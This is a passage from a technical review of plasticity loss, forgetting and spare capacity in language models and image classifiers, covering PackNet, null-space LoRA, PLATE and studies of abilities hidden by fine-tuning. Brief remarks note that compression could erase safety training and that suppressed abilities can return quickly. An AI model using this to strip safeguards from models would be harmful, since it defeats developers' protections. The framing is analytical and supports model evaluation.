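Training length may still matter. In Springer and colleagues' small models, sensitivity grew with the number of training tokens even though the learning rate always fell to zero by the end. However, the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of training length from that of low learning rates.

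Watts and colleagues reduced sensitivity with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model toward weights where the loss stays low even after a small harmful change. They took a version of OLMo-2-1B pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and used the method for another 50 billion. Compared with the same amount of ordinary training, this reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on maths problems by 31%, and the damage from storing each weight in 4 bits by 40%. In smaller models, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay period also reduced forgetting, but sometimes made the base model worse.

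The fine-tuning method matters too. Rofin and colleagues found that, among models fine-tuned to the same training loss, those fine-tuned with a lower learning rate kept more of their general skills. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that OLMo-1B suffers less from overtraining if the switch from pretraining data to instructions is gradual, or if some pretraining data stays in the mix. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining made slightly perturbed fine-tuning runs more likely to reach similar solutions in small vision models, but sometimes less likely in language models.

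Rofin and colleagues describe heavily pretrained models as more plastic because they pick up new features and lose old ones more readily, which is almost the opposite of plasticity loss. Testing whether a model is getting worse at learning requires measuring how well it learns new material separately from how much it retains of the old.

### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) measured this at the AI company Zyphra in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained transformers on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, one language at a time. Each language was a task of 5 billion tokens, so a cycle of eight tasks took 40 billion. They then repeated the cycle with fresh samples of text.

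After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was never part of the main training, and then discarded the copy. They recorded the copy's loss on held-out Vietnamese text throughout this test and took the area under the curve, which is in effect the average loss. A lower value means that the model learned faster or started with a lower loss. They compared each value with the same model's value after the first cycle, so a model's size did not affect its baseline.

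The eight models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. Most models at first got better at learning Vietnamese as they trained on more of the other languages, but further training eventually made every model worse at it. The decline began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model.

Two explanations from earlier experiments can't account for the decline here. The researchers reset the optimizer before every task, so outdated running averages in Adam could not have caused it. They also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up at the start of each task, which rules out the kind of long learning-rate decay that Rofin and colleagues blame for overtraining.

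Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained the models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters on a fixed mixture of all eight languages. These models became worse at learning Vietnamese too, so the decline did not require abrupt changes of language. The 27-million model fell below its first test result after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when training cycled through the languages. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens with the mixture and after 40 billion with the cycles. They did not run the fixed-mixture test on the five larger models.

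The effects were small. Before the trend reversed, the 53-million model's average loss on Vietnamese improved by about 0.5%, and the 314-million model's by a little over 1.5%. The language a model had just been trained on could change the loss by as much. For the 5-million model, the average loss was 3.03 after English and 3.08 after Russian, a difference of 1.7%. To reduce this noise when estimating the turning points, the researchers tested only after Chinese, German and Russian, which had similar effects on Vietnamese, and averaged neighbouring results.

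### Extrapolating to larger models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues then fitted a power law to the turning points:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, excluding the token table, and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks the model trains on before further training starts to make it worse at learning Vietnamese. The table compares the measured turning points with the values from the formula.

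| Parameters | Measured turning point (tasks) | Formula (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

For a model with a billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million. Multiplying by 0.000013 puts the turning point at 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Having seven times as many parameters multiplies this by 7^0.8269, or almost exactly 5, so a model with 7 billion parameters would reach its turning point after about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens.

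Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that both values fit the OLMo results, in which the 1-billion-parameter model declined somewhere after 2.3 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter models showed no decline up to 3 trillion. This is weak support, because any formula that puts the second turning point above 3 trillion tokens would fit the results for the larger models. The two studies also measured different things. OLMo's decline included forgetting, and it may have come partly from the learning-rate schedule.

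Both values also lie well outside the tested range. A billion parameters is about three times as many as the largest model in the study had, and 7 billion is 22 times as many. The exponent has a standard error of about 0.10, and shifting it by that much in either direction, while keeping the line through the middle of the data, changes the estimate for 7 billion parameters to about 5 or 15 trillion tokens.

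An exponent below 1 means diminishing returns. At 0.8269, doubling a model's size delays the turning point by a factor of only about 1.8. But the estimate is less than two standard errors below 1, and a straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law. The power law did better when the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its turning point from the others. The data show fairly clearly that larger models reach the turning point later, but it is less clear whether the benefit shrinks with size.

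The turning point is when a model is best at learning Vietnamese, and the decline afterwards is gradual. The 27-million-parameter model reached its turning point after about 80 billion tokens but took until 320 billion to fall back to the level it had after the first cycle. If the formula held for Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the turning point would be at about 10 trillion. The model would then have ended training slightly worse at learning than at its best, but still far from unable to learn.

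### Dormant neurons in the language-cycle models

The researchers looked for signs of damage inside three of the models, with 12, 53 and 106 million parameters. They used the dormancy score from the Atari experiments and counted a neuron as dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of its layer's average. The models use GELU, so a dormant neuron has low activity relative to its layer but isn't completely inactive.

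In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the neurons in the eighth of nine layers were dormant. In the 106-million-parameter model, nearly 80% of the neurons in the tenth of eleven layers were dormant. The dead neurons in the OPT models, by contrast, were in the first half of the network, so the two kinds of inactivity probably have different causes.

The 12-million model lost the most plasticity of the three, and its ability to learn Vietnamese kept falling after the fifth cycle even though its number of dormant neurons did not increase. This suggests that dormant neurons were not the reason for the decline.

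The 95% figure could reflect a few neurons becoming much more active, rather than the rest becoming quieter. The scores in a layer average 1, so if 95% of its neurons score at most 0.01, the other 5% must average nearly 20 and account for almost all of the layer's activity. The researchers also didn't delete or reset the low-scoring neurons, so nobody knows whether deleting them would have hurt the model or resetting them would have made them more useful.

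Other measurements were no more reliable. Average weight size rose in the 53-million model while it was still getting better at learning, and fell for a long period in the 106-million model while it was getting worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also measured how each attention head spread its attention over earlier tokens. Some heads came to attend almost equally to all earlier tokens, and others to only a few. Heads that spread their attention almost equally became more common before the decline began in the 106-million model, but after it began in the 12-million model. They conclude that they have not found a "smoking gun".

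### More weight decay in pretraining

Weight decay helped image classifiers keep their ability to learn. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested whether it does the same for language models. At each step, the AdamW optimizer applies the gradient update and also multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. λ is usually 0.1, which at a learning rate of 0.0004 removes 0.004% of each weight per step.

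The researchers pretrained models that differed only in λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including maths, medical questions and safer responses to harmful requests. The table compares the λ that gave the lowest loss after pretraining with the λ that gave the best average score on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for the base model | Best λ after fine-tuning |
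|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the model with the weakest decay had the lowest pretraining loss but did worst on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The pretraining loss was 2.6088 with λ = 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0. The λ = 1.0 base model was noticeably worse than the λ = 0.1 model, with a perplexity about 10% higher.

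Because only λ varied, this is good evidence that weight decay caused the improvement. It is less clear that the models became better at learning, because Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the score after fine-tuning, which also depends on what the model could do beforehand. They found that linear classifiers could predict a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from the internal representations of models with stronger decay. Those models may therefore have had less left to learn during fine-tuning.

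Stronger decay also lowered the rank of some attention matrices, by about half at λ = 1.0, and reduced overfitting to the training data. A low-rank weight matrix in one part of a network evidently doesn't have to be a bad sign, even though a falling rank in a layer's *outputs* often accompanied poor learning in image classifiers. Han and colleagues present all three changes as possible explanations, since they could not vary one while holding the others fixed.

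It is uncertain how far the result extends to the models people use most. The longest runs used 210 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what the last OLMo-1B checkpoint had seen, and the researchers tried only four values of λ at that length. They caution that in very large or heavily trained models, the benefit of a better base model may outweigh that of extra plasticity. With stronger decay, fine-tuning also sometimes made the model lose more of its earlier skills. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the standard λ of 0.1 throughout, so their language cycles would be worth repeating with a higher value.

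### Predicting how far a released model can be changed

Benchmark scores for a base model are a poor guide to how well it will respond to further training. In experiments by Han and colleagues and by Yano and colleagues, models that looked worse before fine-tuning were sometimes better afterwards. The number of pretraining tokens helps somewhat in predicting the response, but two models of the same size and token count can respond differently because of their learning-rate schedules or weight decay. Counting dormant neurons would have missed the worst case among the three models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined.

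Anyone with a model's weights can add noise to them and measure how much the loss rises. This gives a rough estimate of how much the model will forget when someone changes it. The test doesn't measure how well the model will learn something new, and it may underestimate forgetting when the changes are large.

Fine-tuning the model is a more direct test, but it takes more than one run, because if one learning rate gives a poor result, another setting may well do better. Watts and colleagues fine-tune each model with many settings and record its loss on both the new data and the pretraining data. The best combinations of the two losses show how much old ability a model must give up to reach a given level on the new task. Someone who wants only the new skill can ignore the loss on pretraining data and accept damage that would make the model useless as a general assistant.

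Long pretraining does little to protect a model against later modification. In OLMo-1B, 700 billion extra tokens of pretraining lowered the fine-tuned scores by 2–3%, and gentler fine-tuning or mixing some pretraining data into the fine-tuning data can reduce that loss. A developer can better judge whether a released model could learn a particular dangerous skill by trying to teach it that skill than by looking at its size and token count.

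## Putting new tasks into spare weights

In 2017, researchers tested free capacity directly by training new tasks into weights that an image classifier could spare. Others have since adapted the idea to language models. It works well for a small number of tasks. The experiments also give some idea of where the spare capacity is, because different methods set aside individual weights, whole neurons, or directions for the new task.

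### PackNet

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, fitted four image-recognition tasks into one network. Their method repeats a short cycle:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. In every layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to recover most of the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
4. Train the zeroed weights on the next task. The frozen weights still take part in the calculation, but they no longer change.
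5. Prune the new task's own weights in the same way, and continue with the next task.

The researchers started from VGG-16, a large classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and added three tasks, which were to classify 200 species of birds, 196 models of cars and 102 kinds of flowers. Every task had its own output layer. The table gives the percentage of test images the network got wrong, averaged over different orders of the three new tasks. The PackNet columns differ in how much of the network they pruned after ImageNet.

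| Task | New output layer only | PackNet, 50% pruned | PackNet, 75% pruned | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 29.33 | 30.87 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 25.72 | 24.95 | 22.57 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 18.08 | 15.75 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 10.09 | 9.75 | 8.65 |

The first column helps separate free capacity from latent ability. A new output layer can only use features the network already has, and it misclassified more than half of the cars. Training the freed weights cut the error to 16–18%, so the network must have learned many new features for recognizing cars. The new weights still build on the frozen ones, so the network didn't learn everything from scratch.

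This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 or 2.5 points, all of it in the first round of pruning. Training the later tasks didn't lower it further, because the weights used for ImageNet were frozen by then.

VGG-16 is an easy case because it is known to have far more weights than it needs. But the method also worked on DenseNet-121, which has 8.6 million parameters compared with VGG-16's 140 million. Pruning half of DenseNet-121's weights raised its ImageNet error by only 0.04 points. Its errors on birds and cars were 2.1 and 2.4 points higher than those of separate networks, and its error on flowers was slightly lower.

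PackNet requires the user to specify the task. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 on its first input from ImageNet training, and bird training later gives it a weight of 3 on its second input. If both inputs are 1, the neuron's sum was 2 after ImageNet training but is now 5. To get the old answer back, the network must switch off the weight added in bird training. PackNet therefore stores a mask, a record of which task first used each weight, and the user must choose the right mask before showing the network a picture, so the network can't run all its tasks on a picture at once. The masks take up little storage, and the four-task network is 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks.

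### Dividing the weights among tasks

Suppose a network has 100 million weights and the engineer prunes 75% of the newly trained weights after each task.

| Task | Weights it can train | Weights it keeps | Weights left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 25 million | 75 million |
| 2 | 75 million | 18.75 million | 56.25 million |
| 3 | 56.25 million | 14.06 million | 42.19 million |

Task n keeps 25 × 0.75ⁿ⁻¹ million weights. The tenth task would keep about 1.9 million, and after 16 tasks about 1 million would still be free.

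Later tasks also have more frozen weights to build on, but this didn't fully make up for their smaller share of spare weights. The error on cars was 16.0% when they were the first task added to VGG-16, 18.3% when they were second and 19.9% when they were third. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest adding the hardest or least related task first.

A fixed share can also give a task more weights than it needs. When the researchers pruned 90% of a new task's weights instead of 75%, the task kept only 5% of the whole network. After retraining, the error on birds was 24.7%, up from 24.1% before pruning, and the error on cars rose by about two percentage points.

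Mallya and Lazebnik also tried to free whole filters, which are neurons that an image classifier applies at every position in the picture. Freeing whole filters lets an engineer disconnect the new filters from the old ones and run all the tasks together without masks. But the researchers could remove only about 30% of the filters before ImageNet accuracy suffered badly, and nearly all of those were in the last few layers. With bird classification as the only added task, the error was 35.7%, hardly better than with a new output layer alone, compared with 24.2% when they freed individual weights.

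The two versions freed different amounts of the network and used different rules to choose what to remove, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, it suggests that most of the usable capacity in VGG-16 was scattered among neurons needed for the old task.

### Why an orthogonal update forgets nothing

Masks are unnecessary if the new task's changes have no effect on old inputs. Consider a layer with weight matrix W that receives an input vector h and computes Wh. If training adds ΔW to the weights, the layer computes

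(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

If ΔWh = 0 for every h that the old task produces, the update does not change this layer's outputs on the old task. The next layer then receives the same inputs as before, and if its update and those of later layers meet the same condition, the final output does not change either. The network forgets nothing about the old task, however large the updates are. Researchers call such an update orthogonal because each row of ΔW is perpendicular to every h from the old task.

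If a neuron's two inputs are always equal on the old task, as in (2, 2) or (5, 5), its weights have a spare direction of this kind. Adding (0.3, −0.3) to the weights doesn't change the neuron's sum for either pair, but changes it by 0.9 for (4, 1), an input from the new task. The neuron can therefore learn the new task even if it is always active on the old one.

*Beyond Retention* (2026) traces this approach to Gradient Projection Memory, a 2021 method that removes the part of each new-task gradient that lies in directions earlier tasks used. The paper argues that nobody can compute and store all the necessary directions for a large language model.

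That may be true for everything a language model can do, but it is feasible for a single ability. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) studied two small Qwen2.5 models trained to solve maths problems with reinforcement learning. They ran maths problems through each model and recorded the inputs to its layers. They found the main directions that held 99% of the inputs' energy (their total squared size) and treated the others as spare.

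In the 3-billion-parameter model, an average of 34% of the directions at the input to the attention blocks were spare. The figures for two of the feed-forward matrices were 29% and 45%. Early layers had a larger share of spare directions than late ones. At the attention inputs, the share fell from 67% in the first layer to 19% in one of the last. Directions that worked could be found with as few as 64 example problems.

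Fang and colleagues then trained a LoRA correction that could act only along the spare directions. The table shows average accuracy on nine new tasks, each learned separately, and accuracy on maths afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 63.8% of the maths problems. MiLoRA, an earlier method, starts the correction in directions where the weights are weak but then lets it change in any direction.

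| Method | New task | Maths afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 84.7% | 13.9% |
| MiLoRA | 82.6% | 15.8% |
| LoRA limited to spare directions | 84.6% | 63.2% |

The restriction barely reduced performance on the new tasks and preserved nearly all of the model's maths ability. MiLoRA did little better than ordinary LoRA, so the restriction has to hold throughout training, not just at the start.

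Ordinary LoRA may look worse here than it is. Most of the new tasks call for a short answer, and a model trained on short answers may stop working through maths problems step by step. That would sharply lower its maths score even if it could still solve the problems.

The protection extended to maths tests that the researchers hadn't used to find the directions. After the model learned one of the new tasks, its accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems was 84.3%, compared with 84.2% before. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science and maths fell from 65.9% to 63.6%. These tests are fairly close to the ability that the method was designed to protect, so the experiment provides little evidence about poetry or translation.

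### How PLATE finds spare directions without old data

Fang and colleagues needed examples of the ability they wanted to keep. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep everything, because companies rarely release their pretraining data and a small sample can't cover it all. Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, therefore estimates the spare directions from the weights alone. The update to each layer is

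ΔW = BAQᵀ

Qᵀ first measures the layer's input along k chosen directions. A then combines these k measurements into r numbers, and B sends them to r chosen neurons. PLATE picks B and Q before training and freezes them, so training changes only A, which starts at zero.

To choose the neurons for B, PLATE compares each neuron's incoming weights with those of a sample of other neurons in the layer. It takes the r neurons whose weights are most similar to the others', on the theory that changing one of many near-copies does little harm. These neurons are redundant but not necessarily dormant, since they may be very active even though other neurons respond to much the same thing.

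PLATE computes the directions for Q from W_f, the matrix of incoming weights of the neurons it will not change. It uses the eigenvectors of W_fᵀW_f with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the input directions to which those neurons respond most weakly. A threshold τ determines how many directions the update may use. At τ = 0.98, PLATE excludes the strongest directions, which account for about 98% of the weights' energy, and leaves the rest for the new task.

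Suppose the unchanged neurons in a two-input layer have weights (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 1.1). They respond strongly to the sum of the inputs and hardly at all to the difference, which has only about 0.02% of the energy. PLATE would let the new task use the difference. This is also the spare direction in the earlier example, but PLATE finds it without using any old inputs.

The method assumes that training fits the weights to the data, so the old data rarely used directions where the weights are weak. Cosentino tested this on Qwen2.5-3B by taking the eight strongest directions of each weight matrix and measuring how much of the variation in real inputs they captured. They captured 26 times as much as eight random directions in one set of feed-forward matrices, 11 times as much in another set, and 6.5 times as much in the attention blocks' query matrices. In the value matrices, they captured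 only 1.6 times as much, and the 32 strongest directions captured slightly less than 32 random ones. The assumption is therefore reasonable for most of the matrices tested, but not all.

### What PLATE preserved

In the main experiment, Cosentino fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. Both LoRA and PLATE improved the model's scores on maths tests by about 13 points. LoRA lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by about 16 points, while PLATE barely lowered it.

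But PLATE's advantage over LoRA depends on how many weights are trainable. Cosentino also fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B to follow instructions and varied this number. With few trainable weights, LoRA learned more. As the number grew, PLATE kept improving and the amount of maths it forgot barely changed, while LoRA soon stopped improving and forgot much more maths. PLATE also has more settings to choose, and a bad choice can leave it with too little room to learn.

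### Directions or neurons?

PLATE restricts both the directions and the neurons. To test which restriction matters, Cosentino replaced each with alternatives while keeping the number of trainable weights the same. The test used a small network that learned to read the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. Drift measures how far the network's predicted probabilities for the old digits moved from their original values.

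| Version | Drift | Forgetting of 0–4 (points) | Accuracy on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATE | 0.009 | 0.20 | 95.03% |
| Random neurons | 0.006–0.007 | about 0.19 | 94.75% |
| Least redundant neurons | 0.006–0.007 | about 0.19 | 94.61% |
| Random or high-energy directions | 0.076–0.113 | 1.5–2.4 | slightly higher than PLATE |

Choosing the wrong directions multiplied drift by 8 to 12 and forgetting by about 10, while choosing the wrong neurons didn't affect forgetting and made the network only slightly worse at learning the new digits. The pattern was the same but weaker when Qwen2.5-3B learned Middle English. Random directions multiplied drift on ordinary English by two to three, and random neurons hardly changed it.

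The choice of neurons matters little because of how the update acts on old inputs. For an old input h, it adds BAQᵀh to the layer's output. If the directions are well chosen, Qᵀh is close to zero, so the update adds almost nothing, whichever neurons receive it. In these tests, the useful slack was in the directions rather than in particular neurons. This is consistent with the PackNet result, where freeing whole filters gave the new task little usable capacity.

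The controls don't show that dormant neurons are useless for new tasks, because they compared redundant neurons with random ones and nobody checked how many of either were dormant. Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also work by changing very active neurons, so a count of dead neurons could badly underestimate how much a network can still learn.

Some models are built so that their spare capacity is in particular parts. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a language model with a memory layer, a large table from which the model reads only a few slots for each input. The method trains only the slots that the model reads often for the new text and rarely for a sample of general text. Training the memory layer without this selection still caused catastrophic forgetting.

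### Weak directions are not always empty

Two other studies support the idea that new learning does less damage in directions where the weights are weak. In *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models*, Jo and Kim (2025) trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on 11 image datasets in a row. Average forgetting was 2.57% when the updates used the weakest directions of the weight matrices, compared with 4.44% for the strongest directions and 4.57% for random ones. The strongest directions were slightly better for learning the current task.

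*GCPO* (2026) found a larger difference when training GLM4-9B, a language model, with reinforcement learning. The model scored 74.56% on a maths test when updates avoided the main directions of the weights, compared with 66.47% when updates were in random directions. Forcing the updates into the main directions made performance collapse.

But a weak direction can still carry information. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) removed the singular values of a small language model's weight matrices one tenth at a time. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle tenths. They point out that a rectangular matrix has no singular values near zero when training starts, so training may have produced any that end up unusually small.

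This matters for PLATE because a layer can respond weakly to a direction for two reasons. Its inputs may never vary in that direction, in which case a new task can use it safely. Or the inputs may vary a lot in that direction but the layer has learned to ignore it, in which case new weights there would bring back what training had suppressed. The weights alone don't always show which reason applies, which may be one reason why methods that use actual inputs protect a chosen ability so well.

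Weak directions can also become important during later training. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of its singular values before fine-tuning did not clearly change its final accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning lowered accuracy sharply. They suggest that compressing a fine-tuned model this way could erase its safety training.

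### Why approximate protection allows some forgetting

The guarantee for orthogonal updates requires ΔWh to be exactly zero on every old input. In practice, old inputs usually vary a little in every direction, so methods like these protect old behaviour only approximately. Cosentino proves, under certain assumptions, that some forgetting is always possible in that case.

Let S be the set of updates that a method allows. Define ε(S) as the largest typical change in the network's outputs on old data that any allowed update of size 1 can cause, to a first approximation. If ε(S) is zero, no small allowed update affects the old outputs to that approximation. If it is greater than zero, then for small enough ρ there is an allowed update of size ρ that raises the old task's loss by at least

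½ × μ × ρ² × ε(S)², apart from terms of order ρ³

The proof uses a step of length ρ in the allowed direction that changes the old outputs most. This step changes them by about ρε(S). Cosentino assumes that the old loss curves upwards by at least μ times the square of any change in the old outputs. Because the network was well trained on the old task, the old loss has almost no slope at the starting weights, so this curvature determines how much the loss rises.

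With μ = 1, ε(S) = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the increase is at least about 0.005. Halving ε(S) through better protection cuts this lower bound to a quarter, but the bound reaches zero only when ε(S) does.

The theorem is about the worst update that a method allows. It means that no approximate method can be guaranteed to avoid forgetting. Such a method may still forget nothing in practice, because training on a new task may never move the weights in the direction of that worst update.

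Cosentino also derives an upper limit on forgetting that is proportional to ε(S)². This limit is better understood as a reason to keep drift low than as a guarantee, because the derivation leaves out part of the curvature. When Cosentino measured the missing part in a digit-reading network, it was typically about 21 times as large as the part the derivation keeps, even in PLATE's own directions, and about 350 times as large in other directions.

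PLATE also depends on redundancy in the model, and pruning a model to make it cheaper to run removes some of that redundancy. Cosentino used an existing method to compress Qwen2.5-3B by 20% or 30% before teaching it Middle English. The model still learned, but the version compressed by 30% lost more of its ordinary English.

### How quickly the room runs out

PackNet uses up its weights on a fixed schedule, but it is harder to tell when a network runs out of spare directions. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) trains small image classifiers to forget selected knowledge, one request after another, while keeping the corrections from interfering with each other. The number of free directions fell steadily for about 15 requests and then levelled off at around 23. From then on, requests had less effect. The classifiers retained the knowledge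 they were supposed to keep until there had been more than 24 requests.

PLATE recalculates its directions after each task. In a series of four tasks involving digits, the network reached at least 97% accuracy on every new task, but its accuracy on the first fell from 97.3% to 90.9% by the end. Cosentino recommends the method for short series of tasks and doesn't claim it would work indefinitely.

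Jo and Kim are more optimistic. In CLIP's fullest layer, they found that about 321 of 768 directions were spare at the start and about 314 were still spare after ten tasks. The number of spare directions also stayed stable over a series of 50 tasks made from CIFAR-100, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 65.9% before training on them to 71.9% at the end.

These counts may make the supply of spare directions look larger than it is. Jo and Kim call a direction spare if it falls outside the strongest ones that hold 95% of a weight matrix's energy. Training on a new task can store something useful in small weights, and the directions it used will then still count as spare, so training on the next task can overwrite them. Forgetting on earlier tasks is therefore a better sign of crowding than the number of directions left. Jo and Kim acknowledge that the directions might still fill up over a much longer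 series of tasks.

The number of protected directions can also matter. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025), which trains language models in a similar way, reports that performance drops sharply if this number is wrong, and that dividing up the spare capacity in advance can hinder training on a long series of tasks. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, however, maths results held up whether they protected 80% or 99% of the inputs' energy, and dropped sharply only at 75%.

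New tasks don't always need separate capacity, however. In *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on 10 or 20 tasks in a row and gave each task its own LoRA correction. After each task, they tested whether the existing corrections were enough, and if so, they discarded the new one. Depending on the order of the tasks, the classifier needed only 5 to 8 corrections for 10 tasks and 6 to 14 for 20, with no loss of average accuracy. With only one or two corrections, accuracy eventually fell.

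All the tasks in each series came from the same collection of images, so they probably overlap a good deal. Unrelated tasks would probably need more room. The number of tasks that fit into a network therefore depends on how much they have in common with each other and with what the network has already learned, and can't be predicted by counting its spare weights or directions.

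## Fine-tuning that switches old abilities on and off

Mallya and Lazebnik knew what their classifier had learned and when, because each task had its own training set. Nobody has a comparable record for a large language model, so a skill that appears after fine-tuning could be new or could have been latent in the model already. To tell which, researchers have studied models whose abilities they know exactly and compared them with models that never had the ability.

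### Counting letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used two kinds of small transformer in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. For one kind, they wrote a short program and compiled it into the network's weights with a tool called Tracr, so they knew exactly what the network computed. They trained the other kind on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar, with markers in each string that named a task, such as counting how often the letter *a* occurs.

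In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues took networks that could count *a*'s and fine-tuned them to count *b*'s. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting the *a*'s and adding one. They call a small addition like this a "wrapper", because the old ability keeps running underneath it. Given a string with four *a*'s and nine *b*'s, a network using this wrapper would answer 5 instead of 9.

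Whether a network used the shortcut depended on its pretraining. If only 0.1% of its counting examples had been about *b*, the fine-tuned network did well only on strings that fit the pattern. When 30% were about *b*, it learned to count *b*'s properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

Counting of *a*'s quickly got worse in networks that took the shortcut, but two tests suggested that the ability was still there. First, the researchers trained linear classifiers to read the number of *a*'s from the activity in each layer, and in most cases these worked about as well as in the original network. Second, they looked for neurons whose removal would improve counting. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the ability, and the network got worse at the fine-tuning task. Deleting a few neurons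 can't teach a network to count, so the ability must have survived. In the compiled networks, too, attention stayed on the *a*'s after gentle fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate could do more damage. In networks with little training on *b*, the classifiers then predicted the number of *a*'s less accurately. The finding that fine-tuning rarely changes underlying abilities therefore holds best for small learning rates.

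### Relearning speed as evidence

Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned networks to count *a*'s again. If a skill returns after very little training, most of what it requires was probably still in the weights, because each gradient step changes the weights only slightly and a few examples can't contain much information about a complicated skill.

However, some skills are quick to learn from scratch, so the number of steps means little without a control, a comparable model that never had the skill. In the counting experiment, the control was a network pretrained on *b*'s instead of *a*'s. It needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*'s perfectly, and did so only at the larger learning rate. The fine-tuned networks recovered the skill in 100 to 1,000 steps if their pretraining had included plenty of *b*'s, and in about 3,000 if it had included few. The slower recovery took only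 a third fewer steps than the control, so it is much weaker evidence.

The researchers repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. They used several fine-tuning methods to stop the models from writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control model had never been trained on a story with a twist. The table gives the percentage of stories that a classifier labeled as having a twist.

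| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models with strong suppression | 12 | 44–56 | 69–81 | 75–81 |
| Four models with weaker suppression | 31–69 | 81–88 | 50–81 | 75–94 |
| Control | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The first row is the fairest comparison because its models started level with the control. They were ahead after 30 and 300 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000. Nearly all the percentages match rounded sixteenths, so each may come from only 16 stories, and small differences mean little.

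### How long a hidden ability lasts

An ability that fine-tuning has hidden can still disappear with further training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could be written in several equivalent forms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these forms. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms but could still interpret them. Replacing a permitted form in the input with an equivalent missing one hardly changed the model's internal representation. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

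Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how weights move under Adam, whose steps are roughly as large as the learning rate η. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

D/η for a steady push, and (D/η)² for random pushes

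Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression take ten times as long, and the loss of understanding a hundred times as long. Experiments with three learning rates fit this prediction. The prediction may also help explain why old abilities survived better at the smaller learning rate in Jain and colleagues' networks.

The pattern was similar in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French text began to deteriorate only after about step 100. If the researchers reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered it at once. If they reintroduced it later, the model relearned it much more slowly. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model never had an ability, since the model may have lost it.

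### Models that never saw the topic

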